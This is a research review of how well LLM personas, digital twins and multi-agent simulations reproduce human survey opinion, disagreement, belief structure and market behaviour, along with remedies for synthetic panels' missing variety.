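Smith and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, which Pew published in September. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

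A panel can understate disagreement and also exaggerate differences between groups. The table shows how, using invented numbers for a yes-or-no question and a population split evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

| | People | Exaggerated panel | Flattened panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who say yes | 65% | 95% | 52% |
| Republicans who say yes | 35% | 5% | 48% |
| Everyone who says yes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
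| Chance that two Democrats disagree | 45.5% | 9.5% | 49.9% |
| Chance that a Democrat and a Republican disagree | 54.5% | 90.5% | 50.1% |

In the exaggerated panel, the parties are too far apart and the members of each party are too much alike. These errors cancel out in the total. In all three columns, half the population says yes, and two people picked at random have a 50% chance of disagreeing. The disagreement ratio would be 1 for both synthetic panels, so a researcher would have to look at each party separately to see that anything was wrong.

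Pew's two findings are also closely related. If a panel exaggerates a group's support for something from 65% to 95%, it removes most of the disagreement within that group. The effect on disagreement across the whole population depends on the question. If both parties lean the same way and the panel pushes both towards 95%, that disagreement falls too.

### Worse than no group differences at all

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested whether personas predict groups' survey answers better than a baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer. It covered three leading models and ten US and Canadian surveys, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than the baseline.

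In the table above, giving both parties the average of 50% would be wrong by 15 points for each. The exaggerated panel is wrong by 30 points, and the flattened panel by 13. More generally, with two groups of equal size, a panel that gets the overall average right does worse than this baseline only if it more than doubles the gap between the groups or reverses it, not if it just shrinks the gap.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses the real survey's average, which a model has to estimate. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from getting that average wrong. But Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and a wrong overall average wouldn't explain that.

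The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They also distorted groups differently, sometimes misrepresenting the same group in different directions on the same question. A researcher who compared two models could notice such a conflict but wouldn't know which model was closer to the truth.

### When do models exaggerate, and when do they flatten?

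The evidence doesn't support correcting a model's group differences by dividing them by a fixed number. That would work only if models always exaggerated the differences by the same factor.

The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which tested four models on the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It found the same two failures in every model on both surveys. *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article about the study, reports that the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large, enough to make them less accurate than the survey average.

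By the same account, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the top one in 50% of the comparisons from the General Social Survey and 72% of those from the World Values Survey. In 28% of the World Values Survey comparisons, the simulated data showed group differences that were absent from the human data. A larger model fixed neither problem, though a prompt that asked for a distribution of answers closely reproduced the overall distributions.

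*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a direct test for invented differences. A researcher changes one demographic field in a persona, such as sex, keeps everything else the same and measures how much the answer changes. Every field the models received affected their answers, including in ways that human data did not support.

Other studies found the opposite error, with synthetic respondents agreeing more than people do. Pipeline Mag reports that the Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy, asked 604 professionals and 120 synthetic respondents about job terminology. Among product managers, 44% of the people and 93% of the synthetic respondents used terms based on "UX", short for user experience. The overall figures were closer, about 70% and 84%, because nearly all the synthetic respondents gave the most common answer. The people also used more than 50 different labels, compared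 with about a dozen for the synthetic respondents, but a group five times as large would probably produce more labels anyway.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) also found that models made groups look too similar. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, especially for religion and ethnic origin. In Ratto's results, by contrast, the models erased group differences on some questions about circumstances, such as access to services and other lived experience, but widened differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

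Models may exaggerate differences that people often write about, such as those between political parties, and miss less familiar ones. Pipeline Mag similarly suggests that models may flatten differences between jobs while exaggerating those linked to identity. This idea is reasonable but doesn't explain all the evidence. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS and found that it pulled every party group towards an even split. Ratto found that the direction of the error depended on the topic, so a researcher would need human answers on that topic to know which correction to make.

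### Familiar questions and new ones

THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. Pollsters have asked these questions for years, and the results are widely published. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points.

The error was 6.6 points overall, but 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. One would expect this from the flattened panel above, where too little support among Democrats offsets too much among Republicans.

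Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger panel averages out random variation between answers, but it can't correct an error that all the personas share. For a random sample of 500 people, the standard error on an evenly divided question is about 2.2 points, so there was little random error for the extra personas to remove.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in these results, but its findings broadly agree with those of researchers who have no such interest. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse. In an earlier comparison with 1,500 US adults, *Synthetic Sampling Report II* (Morris, Leff and Enns) found that switching to GPT-5 and adding voter turnout and a marker of each person's attitudes did not reliably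 improve accuracy. Knowing one of a person's attitudes is apparently a poor substitute for knowing their earlier answer to the same question, which helped a great deal in the experiments on belief updating.

Forecasting elections avoids leakage, because nobody knows the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts from synthetic data and same-day polling averages with the actual margins between the two main candidates in 14 races. The typical error was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polling averages. With only 14 races, this difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers only averages, not how voters differ.

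### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

People who support higher taxes are more likely to support gun control, but many hold one view without the other. Political scientists call the strength of such links between opinions "constraint".

In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. They gave each model personas with demographic traits and estimated the correlation between every pair of attitudes. Because most survey questions offer only a few answer categories, they used polychoric correlations, which estimate the correlation between the continuous opinions assumed to lie behind those categories.

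They then summarised the correlations in two ways. The first was the share of all variation that a single dimension could explain, such as a scale from left to right. If every pair of the 52 attitudes had a correlation of 0.12, this share would be about 14%. If every correlation were 0.36, it would be about 37%. (These are the average strengths that Park and colleagues found for people and for demographic simulations, on other questions.)

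The second summary used the determinant of the correlation matrix, a number that is 1 if all the attitudes are unrelated and 0 if at least one can be calculated exactly from the others. This measure can detect links that don't lie along the main dimension.

On both measures, the personas' beliefs were much more tightly linked than people's. The personas also placed too much weight on the main dimension and lacked the weaker patterns found among people. For example, a human sample might include many people who are left-wing on taxes and conservative on crime. If personas follow a single left–right scale, too few of them will hold this mix of views.

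Barrie and Cerina also found that accounting for the traits in the persona weakened the links between beliefs far more for the models than for people. A persona's opinions therefore tend to agree with each other largely because the model infers them from the same few traits. People's opinions are also linked in ways that demographics don't explain, perhaps through their families, their work or an argument that convinced them.

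*Plausible but Not Valid* likewise found answers that were too coherent and covered too narrow a range. It warns that if researchers publish such answers as human data, later models may train on them. Human data would then become a less reliable benchmark, because some of it would come from models.

### A detailed copy of each person

Digital twins should predict individuals better than demographic personas do, and Park and colleagues' twins did. The most detailed ones matched people's survey answers 92% as often as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. An earlier version based on interviews reached 85% on the same measure.

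*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly at Columbia Business School, reports results that look much worse. The team built twins from people's answers to 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The questions included tests of risk preference and cognitive biases, and took an average of 145 minutes to answer. The team gave each person's full answers, about 128,000 characters, to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and ran it at temperature 0.

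The same people and their twins then took part in 19 studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job. Some studies repeated earlier work, but others were new or unpublished, which reduces the risk of leakage.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as

1 − (average absolute difference between person and twin) / (range of the scale).

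A difference of one point on a scale from 1 to 5 would therefore count as 75% accuracy. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%. In an earlier study of the same group, using different tasks, people's repeated answers matched each other with 81.7% accuracy.

The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.197 with those of the people they represented. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins' answers contained some information about individual differences, but a correlation of 0.197 explains less than 4% of the variation.

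The twins also disagreed with each other too little. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 outcomes. Their mean answer was off by an average of 0.352 human standard deviations, so it estimated the population average about as accurately as the mean answer of eight to ten randomly chosen people would.

Gupta's *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Science News, September 2026) covers a study that also found that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent. That study may be a later publication of the same work, so the story shouldn't count as a second result.

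### What did the extra detail add?

Peng and colleagues compared the full twins with personas that had only 14 demographic facts. The full twins were not significantly more accurate, and their average answers were no closer to the human average. But the extra detail raised the correlation with individual answers and widened the spread of the twins' answers.

The difference was especially clear for a question about lack of control. Adding the full profiles raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy barely changed, from 89.2% to 90.7%. The demographic personas' answers were already close to most people's, but they didn't show who would answer higher or lower than others, which the detailed twins' answers did to a fair extent.

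A summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full profile. It included scores and percentile ranks, such as how extraverted the person was compared with others. The amount of text therefore seems to matter less than whether it shows how the person differs from others.

To match the twins' correlation, XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, would have needed answers from about 180 participants in the study being predicted. The twins need no answers from that study, which could make them useful for a new question. But they do need a long profile of each person, so the method is cheap only if a researcher can reuse the profiles many times.

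The twins did better on social and personality questions than on political ones. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Pollsters would therefore get the worst results on politics, the topic they most often study, and for some of the people who are hardest to represent.

### Why twins can score both 92% and 0.2

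The mega-study's accuracy of 74.8 is about 92% of the human retest figure of 81.7. Park and colleagues reported the same relative score, although the two studies measured accuracy differently. So a relative accuracy of 92% is compatible with a correlation of about 0.2 for individual outcomes.

Even random answers score well on relative accuracy, so a high score is less impressive than it seems. In the mega-study, answers drawn at random from the scale had an accuracy of 62.9%, or 77% of the retest figure. The twins closed about 63% of the gap between random answers and the retest figure. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because a program can beat it without knowing anything about the people it is imitating. If people's answers were spread evenly across a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would have an accuracy of 75%.

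Correlations also depend on what the researcher compares. For each question, Peng and colleagues tested whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. Park and colleagues instead compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. Park and colleagues found higher correlations, but part of such a correlation arises because some questions get high answers from almost everyone, including the twins.

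Suppose the average answers to different questions vary as much as people vary around each average. A panel that gave everyone the average answer to every question would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with a typical person's real answers across questions. The correlation across people on a single question, which is the relevant one for studying disagreement, would be undefined because everyone in the panel would give the same answer.

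There is also a trade-off between predicting individuals and reproducing the spread. Suppose the twins have the right average and a correlation r with people, and let s be their disagreement ratio. Measured in units of the human variance, their average squared error is

1 + s² − 2rs.

This is smallest when s = r. The table shows the results for r = 0.2.

| Panel | Disagreement ratio | Average squared error |
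|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the average answer | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best predictions of individuals | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Same spread as people | 1 | 1.60 |

When a model has little information about a person, its most accurate prediction is close to the average. A researcher who selects for accuracy will therefore choose a panel with too little disagreement. Widening the spread to the human level would fix the disagreement ratio, but the individual predictions would be less accurate than predicting the same answer for everyone, because most of the panel's many strong opinions would be assigned to the wrong people.

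The trade-off shrinks as the correlation rises. At r = 0.9, the panel with the most accurate predictions would have 90% of the human spread. Better information about each person could therefore improve both accuracy and spread, while widening the spread without it improves only the spread. Which persona holds which opinion may not matter for a poll that reports only the share of people who hold each view, but it does matter for a researcher who wants to know which voters would change their minds, or why two people with the same demographics disagree.

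## Personas that trade or talk with one another

In most of the studies so far, each persona answered alone. People form many of their beliefs while watching prices or listening to each other, and this can change how much they disagree. Small differences between traders may grow into a price bubble, or a conversation may remove initial differences. Economists and psychologists have studied both situations with human groups, so some of these simulations can be compared with human results.

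### A market made of forecasts

In one common laboratory market, six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they get. They can't see each other's forecasts. A computer sets the price in each round:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's fundamental value (the value today of its future dividends). If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast that everyone shares nearly comes true even when it is far from the fundamental value. Participants who expect a rising price to keep rising will therefore push it up, and the market has a bubble when this raises the price far above 60.

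Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, gave much the same instructions to groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents. They ran the models in early 2024, so the results are now history. They also ran a market in which higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers expect a high price and grow too much. To describe how each participant forecast, they estimated

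forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + c × last price change.

The number c measures trend-following. It averaged 0.67 among people in the market where forecasts reinforce the price and zero in the other market. GPT-4 came close to both figures, while GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did in the first market.

The agents' forecasting rules varied less than people's. In the reinforcing market, some people started from the last price and added the trend, while others also gave weight to their own earlier forecasts. The agents did not form a separate cluster that used the first rule.

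None of the agents had a persona, so any differences between them began as sampling noise, and each agent's record of its own forecasts could then preserve those differences. In one GPT-3.5 market, noise seems to have ended a bubble. An agent cut its forecast by 2.5 while its written reasoning still predicted a further rise. The price stopped growing, and the other agents eventually lowered their forecasts too. No agent had changed its stated view when the crash began, although the price chart looks like that of a human crash.

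### Fifteen models and six human markets

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran the reinforcing market with 15 models, again with six agents and no personas. They defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The table compares some of the models with six human markets from a 2008 experiment.

| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
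|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 204 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Qwen3-14B behaved most like people overall, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as theirs and took much longer to deflate. The resemblance also depends on having reasoning switched on, since the model formed a bubble in all 20 markets with reasoning and in none of 40 without it. The most capable models mostly worked out that the asset was worth 60 and forecast that, which is sensible but unlike what people did.

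Fourteen of the 15 models either always formed a bubble or never did. Human groups formed bubbles in five of six markets, which is only weak evidence that they vary more.

Agents within the same market did make different forecasts. Saxena and colleagues split the average squared forecast error into a part due to differences between agents and a part due to error the whole group shared. In four of the five models that formed bubbles, the shared part was larger, and the human markets had a similar split. So copies of one model can have a fairly realistic balance between disagreement and shared error without any personas. This is consistent with the earlier finding about forecasting rules, because agents that follow nearly the same rule can still make different forecasts in a given round.

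Markets with six different models were much less predictable. Only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, yet 26 of the 50 mixed markets had a bubble. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast 60 or close to it when trading with their own copies. They can't both have kept forecasting 60 in the mixed markets, because the price rose well above 650, which would then have been roughly the limit.

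The researchers then put Gemini and GPT-5 Mini in separate markets, each with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models started with forecasts near 60, then switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned them too little. Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast and earned an average of 536 points per round out of a possible 1,300, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles were sharper with Gemini and more gradual with GPT-5 Mini. A model's behaviour among its own copies is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves among different models.

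One concern is that the stronger models may have seen the original experiment in their training data. o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could all identify it from its instructions, though none could give the height of the human bubbles. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognising the experiment, so its resemblance to people is harder to attribute to memorisation.

### From stated belief to trade

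Forecasts set the price directly in those markets, but agents that trade also have to act on their forecasts. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets for each of 14 models, with 20 copies of the model trading shares for 20 rounds. They also ran markets that mixed two models, with 12 copies of each. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. Every agent's prompt included this value and instructions to be rational and maximise profit.

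In each round, the agents updated their written plans and forecast the price for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds ahead. They earned a bonus for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. They also placed orders, and a program set the price at which the most shares would trade.

On average, prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as they often do in human markets. The typical error relative to 14 depended heavily on the model, at about 11 units with Llama 3.1 70B and about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B.

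The agents extrapolated from recent returns. When the latest round's return was 10 percentage points higher, their forecasts were about 1.2 points higher at the shortest horizon and 4.4 points higher at the longest. Ouyang and Sui conclude that extrapolation grows with the horizon. But returns have more time to build up over ten rounds, and 4.4 points is less than half a point per round, so the agents seem to have expected the trend to continue but fade.

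The agents' trades followed their forecasts. An agent that expected a return 10 percentage points higher was about 5 points more likely to be a net buyer at the shortest forecast horizon and about 2 points more likely at the longest. Ouyang and Sui describe this link as much tighter than among human investors, citing the weak link in the Vanguard survey.

The comparison is rough because one study measured the chance of buying and the other measured the share of a portfolio. Nobody ran the same market with people, so the size of the difference can't be reliably estimated. Still, agents plausibly act on their beliefs more than people do. They have no taxes to pay and no account to log into. Each agent also writes its forecasts just before its orders in the same response, so it generates the orders from text that already includes the forecasts. Vanguard's clients answered a survey and traded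 separately. Asking one copy of an agent for the forecast and another for the order would show how much of the link between them comes from producing both in one response.

Agents traded more in rounds where they disagreed more, as theory predicts for people. But disagreement alone explained only about 3% of the variation in trading volume. The agents in a market also shared one set of instructions, so their disagreement could not have come from assigned traits.

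Ouyang and Sui also tested prompts that strengthened or weakened 20 features of the agents' reasoning, many of them biases. Their paper describes the results as changes in reasoning scores, but those scores range from 0 to 1 and the results range from about 14 to 23, so the results are almost certainly average prices. The average price was 16.96 without an added prompt, 22.28 when the agents were told to chase momentum and 15.44 when they were told not to.

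Only five of the 20 strengthening prompts had a clear effect. Four raised the price, and the fifth, for loss aversion, lowered it to 14.09. Prompts for overconfidence and herding made little difference. An assigned bias can therefore change a whole market, but it doesn't always. Every agent also received the same prompt, so the experiment can't show what happens when biased and unbiased traders trade with each other.

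### Do agents talk the way they answered a survey?

Conversation is another way to check whether a persona acts on its beliefs. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) first asked agents to rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", on a five-point scale. They then used nine yes-or-no questions to measure how open each agent was to changing its mind. Pairs of agents discussed the statement for up to five turns each, and another model rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

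The researchers used theories of human persuasion to predict which pairs should agree, and tested nine small open models with up to 12 billion parameters.

| Expected pattern | Models that passed (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Pairs with more distant preferences agree less | 5 |
| Telling both agents to take a firm stance unites like-minded pairs and divides opposed ones | 1 |
| Pairs who both strongly reject a statement agree more than pairs with different preferences | 0 |
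| With identical preferences, the topic makes no difference | 0 |
| More open pairs agree more | 7 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | 1 |

Gemma 3 12B, the largest model, passed only the first and fifth tests. As expected, its average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same preference to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. But telling opposed agents to take a firm stance raised their agreement by 0.20 points, and the least open opposed pairs agreed more than the other opposed pairs, although disagreement should have been strongest in these cases.

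The third and fourth tests are less convincing, because the model that rated agreement seems to have made mistakes. In one example, both agents rejected the statement that spring is better than fall. One praised fall, the other complained about spring, and the pair received a 2. Two agents who argued against immigration received a 1. The ratings may reflect whether the agents agreed with the statement instead of whether they agreed with each other. That would lower the scores of pairs who share a dislike, which is the pattern Mooney and colleagues report as incoherence.

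The agents also had no record of their survey answers when they talked. Their prompts contained a demographic profile and, for some, a sentence about the topic. One agent without such a sentence had strongly agreed that beaches are better than mountains, then told its partner that mountains were "more my thing". The mismatch could be sampling noise in the survey answer rather than a failure to act on a belief. Repeating the survey would distinguish these explanations. People should take the same tests, since their self-reports often fail to predict their choices too.

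### Groups that agree too much

Agents that start a conversation with the right opinions may not keep them. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and opinions on questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a short post and another read it and reacted. The agents' initial opinions, on a scale from −2 to 2, had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

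When the statements were false, the final average was −1.33 and the standard deviation only 0.60. The agents had moved towards the facts, whatever their personas. Even a group whose members all began by believing global warming was a hoax ended up rejecting the idea. Agents that never interacted drifted in much the same way when the researchers asked them again, so persuasion was not the main cause.

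Confirmation bias kept the groups more divided. The final standard deviation was 0.87 when personas were told to be less likely to believe contrary information, and 1.24 when they were told to dismiss it completely. Giving less weight to opposing evidence should have this effect, but the study had no human groups for comparison, so it can't show which strength of bias is realistic.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, collected discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, on 107 topics where people tend to disagree. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, exchanged posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then rated it again. The researchers built a digital twin of each person from their demographics, first rating, reasons and first post, and had the twins hold the discussions themselves.

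People's views barely converged during the discussions. The standard deviation of private ratings within a group fell by an average of 0.10 points among people and 0.34 among twins run on Llama 3.1 8B. In public posts it also fell less among people (0.08) than among twins (0.18), but the margins of error overlap heavily. Both people and twins moved towards their partners' views, but the twins moved too far. For example, one participant distrusted the mainstream news both before and after the discussion, while that participant's twin wrote of "a change of heart" and moved from one end of the scale to the other.

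These twins started with the right opinions, so their disagreement disappeared during the conversation. A survey before the conversation would not have revealed the problem. Further training on human discussions made the twins much more like people.

### Does an assigned trait last?

Agents often drift from an assigned opinion, even when it stays in the prompt. This happened in both of Chuang's studies, where the agents had access to their starting opinions throughout. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models abandoned a stated position after pushback that gave them no good reason to.

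The direction of the drift depends on the model. In one standard mathematical account of group opinion, people repeatedly average what they hear with their own starting view, so nobody can end up outside the group's original range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families follow this rule, while others move towards a position that no member held at the start. With those models, the final opinions may depend more on the model than on the personas.

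In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), the program restates each agent's assigned opinion before every post. This may slow opinion drift, but it also builds stubbornness into the design, so if the agents kept disagreeing, that would be weak evidence that the model can simulate lasting disagreement.

Personas shouldn't keep every opinion fixed, because people do change their minds a little in discussion. In an earlier laboratory market, one person forecast the fundamental value for four rounds before switching to the trend, much as Gemini and GPT-5 Mini did. But how someone treats risk or weighs new evidence should stay fairly stable. The instruction to dismiss contrary information kept affecting the group over 100 steps, which suggests that a rule for handling evidence can outlast an assigned opinion, at least when the rule is extreme.

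The question is still open for risk preference, because none of these experiments gave agents different levels of risk aversion and followed them over many rounds. A researcher could ask each agent the same risk questions before and after a market, keeping its trading history in the prompt the second time. Frey and colleagues' six-month retest of people provides a human benchmark.

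## Attempts to restore the missing variety

Synthetic panels usually disagree too little, whether their members answer alone or talk to one another. Researchers have proposed several causes and tried even more remedies, but a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, giving each persona a longer biography won't help if the model gives the same answer whatever the biography contains.

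### How training narrows the answers

To build a chat model, developers first train a base model to continue all kinds of text. They then train it on example instructions and responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many later add preference training, in which the model learns which of two responses raters consider better.

One popular explanation for the missing variety is the raters' own preferences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), raters consistently prefer familiar, typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they do so even when choosing between equally correct responses, so a model that learned their preferences perfectly would still favour conventional answers.

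Preference training can also turn a small majority into near unanimity. Suppose a base model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. In the standard method, the trained model's odds of giving A are

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/b),

where b is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. If b is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that majority answers become over-represented in this way and proposes a different penalty, which only someone training the model can use.

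Experiments that follow a model through its training suggest that preferences are only part of the cause. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave successive versions of one model 10,000 questions to answer as real respondents to the World Values Survey. The respondents came from 12 countries, and each persona was about 60 words long.

| Version | Correct answers | Disagreement ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
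|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread, and preference training restored a little of it. But the base model's wide spread wasn't a success. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, so the base model probably assigned many of its unusual opinions to the wrong people.

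In a different model family, OLMo-2, the damage grew at every stage of training after the base model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to answer at stated rates, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo-2, that share was 24% in the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference training and 44% after the last stage. A Mistral model whose published training includes no preference stage also did much worse than its base version, with 45% of answers having to change against 20%. Extra training on computer code did not harm another base model, so the problem seems to come from learning to follow instructions, not from more training in general.

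These results conflict with work by Liu. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites that work as showing that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and preference training removes it. The training stage that reduces variety the most may depend on the model and the task.

Opinion questions show the same gap between base and chat models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) put 59 economic questions from a Pew survey to three base models and their chat versions. The base models' answers were closer to people's in every comparison. In the base models' answers, the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, were about 70% as large as they were among people, while in the chat models' answers they were twice as large. By earth mover's distance, the answers of two of the three chat models were further from the human answers than an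 even spread over the options would have been.

*SimBench* (2025) found that base models match people best on questions where human opinion is most divided, while chat models do worse on such questions. This is partly automatic, because a model that spreads its answers across the options will resemble a divided population even if it has no information about that population.

Base models are also awkward to use. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that they gave far more invalid answers than chat models and that their valid answers were less stable, while chat models' answers varied less than people's. Companies don't release the base versions of their leading models.

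### Shared knowledge, thin descriptions and correct answers

The personas in a panel usually share one model's knowledge and habits. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families had their own biases towards particular numbers. If a persona's description isn't relevant to the question, a default like this may determine the answer. For questions about inflation, the default might be a published figure, although Rillo's results suggest that memorised figures aren't the whole cause.

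Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another reason the answers may lack variety. A chat model has learned to play one character, a helpful assistant, and may answer as that assistant imitating a respondent. They acknowledge that training could also have made the answers less random without involving such a character.

Persona descriptions with little detail would limit even a perfect model. Ziaei compared real respondents whose personas would have been nearly identical. A model that gave each persona the average answer of such respondents would have a disagreement ratio of about 0.31. But a version of the model trained on survey answers had ratios of 0.70 to 0.87 in the five Western countries and only 0.11 in Nigeria, so the lack of detail can't explain the differences between countries.

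Ziaei concludes that the model did not use useful information about Nigerians, because 0.11 is below what their descriptions would support. This doesn't quite follow, because the model had to pick a single answer from the scale. If the same answer is the most common one for every description, a model that always gives the most likely answer will show no disagreement.

The last cause is the personas' tendency to give the correct answer, which depends on how the researcher asks the questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. On average, people rated false claims 2.04 and true claims 3.13. Personas that rated all the claims in one response averaged 1.77 and 3.45, so they were better than people at telling true from false. When they rated one claim at a time,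 they averaged 2.01 and 2.98 and no longer did better than people.

Models can also converge on the morally "correct" answer. When asked whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife, Ziaei's survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always").

### Adding randomness

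Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it works only if the model already gives other answers a reasonable chance. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's top answer could score 14 points higher than the next one. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allowed, the second answer would then appear about once in 1,100 tries. A 70–30 split between the two answers would need a temperature of about 17.

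Ziaei tried temperatures up to 1 on two survey-trained models. In the larger model, only 3.7% of answers changed, and the disagreement ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. In the smaller one, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the answers came no closer to the human distribution.

Even when a higher temperature widens the spread of beliefs, the added beliefs don't match those of the people the personas represent. If a panel has a disagreement ratio of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4 with the people it represents, adding enough random noise to raise the ratio to 1 cuts the correlation to 0.2.

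Mixing in another model has a similar weakness. Ziaei replaced a random 5% of answers with those of a smaller, much less accurate model, then tested this percentage on answers not used to choose it, though these were to the same six questions in the same countries. The disagreement ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's ratio was still only 0.36.

Jang and colleagues had more success by randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt for each persona. On 100 Pew questions, this cut the share of answers that would have to change to match people's from 46% to 36%, at no extra cost. The gaps between Democrats and Republicans also followed the human gaps more closely, and adding noise alone wouldn't do this.

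The method also helped on questions with fewer options, at least for the model with the least varied answers. But a persona may now hold an opinion because of its position in a list, which is a poor explanation for human disagreement.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can skip the role-play and ask the model what share of a population would choose each answer. Chat models are often better at estimating these shares than at producing the answers one by one. In Jang and colleagues' test, a single request of this kind to GPT-4o reduced the mismatch with people from 46% to 22%. Matching the personas to the actual respondents brought no similar reduction. Asking for shares was also more accurate than role-play on the 25 questions where the estimated shares were least accurate.

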